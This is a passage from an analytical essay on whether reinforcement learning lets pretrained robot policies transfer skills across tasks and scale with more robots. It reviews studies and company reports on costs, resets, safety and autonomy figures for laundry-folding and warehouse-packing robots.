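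The results show that RL can train one shared policy for several tasks instead of a separate specialist for each. Wang and colleagues tested only the tasks the robots had practised and compared the shared policy with other shared policies, so the results don't show that practising making tea improves making cocktails. Distilling specialists into π0.7 didn't show this either.

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project on the same type of robot, did compare training RECAP separately on two restocking tasks with training it jointly on several. Separate training gave success rates of 86% and 75%, and joint training gave 80% and 75%. With 50 trials per figure, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, so joint training showed no clear harm or benefit. But it helped a great deal in Google's 2021 project. One plausible reason is that Google's policy started from almost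 nothing, while a pretrained VLA already has much of what it could learn from one task about another.

### Gains on tasks the robot never practised

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether practicing more tasks makes a policy better at tasks it hasn't practiced. Each task was to pick up one object in one simulated room. They increased the number of tasks from 1 to 144 (12 objects, each in 12 rooms), choosing them so that π0.5's average success rate before practice was always about 30%.

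They compared three ways to learn from practice:

- copying the attempts that succeeded
- leaving the policy unchanged, but having it propose 32 movements at a time and using a learned Q-function to pick the best
- training the policy itself towards movements that the Q-function rates highly.

Training on one task improved the policy at that task but made it worse at picking up other objects. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a Q-function began to improve the policy on tasks the robot had never practised. The gains over the starting policy reached 58 percentage points in new rooms and 39 points with new objects, while copying successful attempts helped much less.

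The second method never changes the policy, so its gains must come from the Q-function, which had learned something about grasping that applied to new objects. If a Q-function can carry over from ladles and pots to knives, a learned reward model that scores progress in similar movements might do the same, although Korniak and colleagues didn't test one.

The kind of variety also mattered. Training on one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while training on more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. Transfer was best between similar shapes. Practice with spatulas helped with knives, and the second method's success at lifting wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects were added to the training set. The third method did best overall but reached only 12% on wine bottles, well below the starting policy, so a robot's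 average success can rise even as it gets worse at a particular task.

This is limited evidence about real robots, partly because all 144 tasks are versions of picking something up. On LIBERO, a simulated test set with more varied tasks, adding training tasks reduced forgetting but did not improve performance on new tasks. Training sixteen tasks together took 2.9 times fewer training steps than training them separately, for similar improvement. But it took the same number of attempts, so training tasks together saves robot time only on tasks the robot doesn't have to practise.

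### Is there a scaling curve for physical robots?

Google's grasping project showed in 2018 that success at one skill, grasping, rises with the number of real attempts. For pretrained policies, the closest result to a scaling curve comes from Pan and colleagues, who varied the number of robots practising restocking for three hours. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-hours to reach 80% |
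|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 | 4.8 |

Pan and colleagues describe the speed-up as near-linear, which is generous, since four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one and used about 65% more total robot time to reach the same level. The speed-up is still useful to a company that needs results quickly, and the larger fleet also reached a higher success rate in the time available.

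But this curve comes from imitation learning. The policy learned through HG-DAgger, a method in which operators take over when the robot is about to fail and the policy imitates their corrections. HG-DAgger needs no reward, but more robots require more human supervision. When Pan and colleagues used RECAP, an RL method, in the same system, it did worse than HG-DAgger, most clearly on restocking. They suggest that an accurate value function is hard to learn across so many different products. If so, a general model of progress could help RL catch up.

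The same project took a policy pretrained on half the available data and tested whether it improved more from additional demonstrations or from practice. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This is good evidence that a robot learns more from its own mistakes than from further demonstrations, whether or not the learning method is RL.

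No published curve seems to show RL on physical robots improving unpractised tasks as the number of practised tasks grows. Korniak and colleagues leave real hardware to future work. Their largest experiment used 200 attempts per task, or 28,800 in total. At the rate of Wang and colleagues' longer run, 16 robots would make that many attempts in 144 hours, and probably less, because picking up a spoon is quicker than making tea. Running the attempts is therefore feasible, but setting up and resetting 144 combinations of object and room would be harder.

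### The costs that remain

If improvement carried over between tasks, robots would need to practice fewer of them. Each task they still had to practice would involve several costs that a reward model would not remove.

Pan and colleagues reduced the need for manual resets by having the robot prepare each new attempt itself, either by taking the next garment from a basket or by preparing the next sheet of cardboard. They report that laundry folding and box assembly ran this way for more than 36 hours without getting worse. In their measured trials, however, people still set up the scene, and the reported output per hour excludes that setup time.

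The share of robot time lost to resets and pauses depends heavily on the length of the task. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots were available for 64 robot-hours and recorded about 60 hours of data, so they lost only about 6% of the time. On Physical Intelligence's much shorter Ethernet task, resets and pauses took up most of the session. Automatic resets would therefore save the most robot time on short, precise tasks. These figures don't include how many people stood beside the robots.

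A policy has to succeed at least occasionally before a reward model can reinforce that success. If a policy assembles a box once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 45% chance of finishing even one in a round of 600 unaided attempts. Korniak and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that the policy could already do sometimes. With SOLE-R1's rewards, policies that started from random movements learned to do 24 of 40 tasks, but most of the 40 were simulated.

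Robots still usually learn real multi-step tasks from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used 337 hours of them, or 42 hours per task. They also used 188 hours of deliberate failures to help the value function detect when an attempt was going wrong, but those recordings contained no successes to imitate.

**Breakage and safety.** A robot that gets a reward of 1 for making a cup of tea gets the same score even if it chips the pot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model safety. It keeps the new policy close to the one trained by imitation, which should discourage wild movements, and an operator can take over. But if the operator is needed to prevent damage, they must stay even when a reward model does the scoring. As an invented example, if one attempt in 500 broke a $200 part, the 1,920 box attempts would cost about $770 in repairs, while having people judge them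 would cost $133 at the wage assumed earlier. A progress model that detected danger early enough to stop the robot could be worth more than one that only scored the result.

Scores given at the end of an attempt can arrive late without holding up the robots, which can carry on with their next attempts. In Wang and colleagues' longer run, a finished attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the central computer, and an updated policy took 38 seconds to reach the robots. A reward model that needed another 20 seconds per attempt would lengthen this round trip by about a quarter. At that speed, scoring all 1,604 attempts would take 8.9 hours of computing, so two copies of the model could keep up with the eight-hour run.

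Scoring during an attempt takes much more computation. If 16 robots each made 30 decisions a second and needed a score after every tenth, they would need 48 scores a second. At 0.36 seconds per query, that would require about 17 copies of Wu and colleagues' progress model running at once, unless each copy could process several queries together. Developers can avoid this by scoring the video afterwards, as long as the robot doesn't need the score to decide when to stop.

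### Robots at work

Companies have begun to report how their robots perform on paid jobs. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two of its customers, Weave and Ultra. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies use π0.6 and have remote staff who take over when a robot gets stuck.

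The best-known figure is 92% autonomy for the laundry robot. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* attributes it to Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine and adds that the warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. Weave measures autonomy as a percentage of total time, so 92% means people control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. The figure doesn't show how many garments needed help, because ten 30-second interventions count the same as one five-minute intervention.

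Ultra reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift but does not say what the percentage measures. If it is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, they helped with about 48 of the 1,320 the robot would pack at 165 an hour. The companies measured their own robots, and a single shift may not be typical.

Greater autonomy lowers labor costs by letting each person look after more robots. A robot that needs help 8% of the time takes up about a twelfth of a person's time. But if one person looked after 12 such robots and they got stuck independently, two or more would need help at once about a quarter of the time. With five robots, that would happen about 5% of the time, so a realistic number is well below 12 unless the robots can wait for help.

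The cost might be tolerable for a home. Jungco (2026) reports in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* that the home version takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold common garments and that remote specialists correct its mistakes. If it also needed help 8% of the time, a specialist would spend about two to seven minutes on each session, which would cost $1 to $3 at $25 an hour.

None of this is evidence for RL, because both companies used versions of π0.6 trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) rather than π∗0.6, which was trained with RL. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50%. Physical Intelligence reports that another company, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of fine-tuning and testing through an online service. Some other users of the service had trouble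 with their network connections, because the model runs on a remote computer.

RL could still matter a good deal in these jobs. If it halved the share of time a laundry robot spends under human control, as it roughly halved failures on the hardest π∗0.6 tasks, autonomy would rise from 92% to 96%, and each person could look after about twice as many robots.
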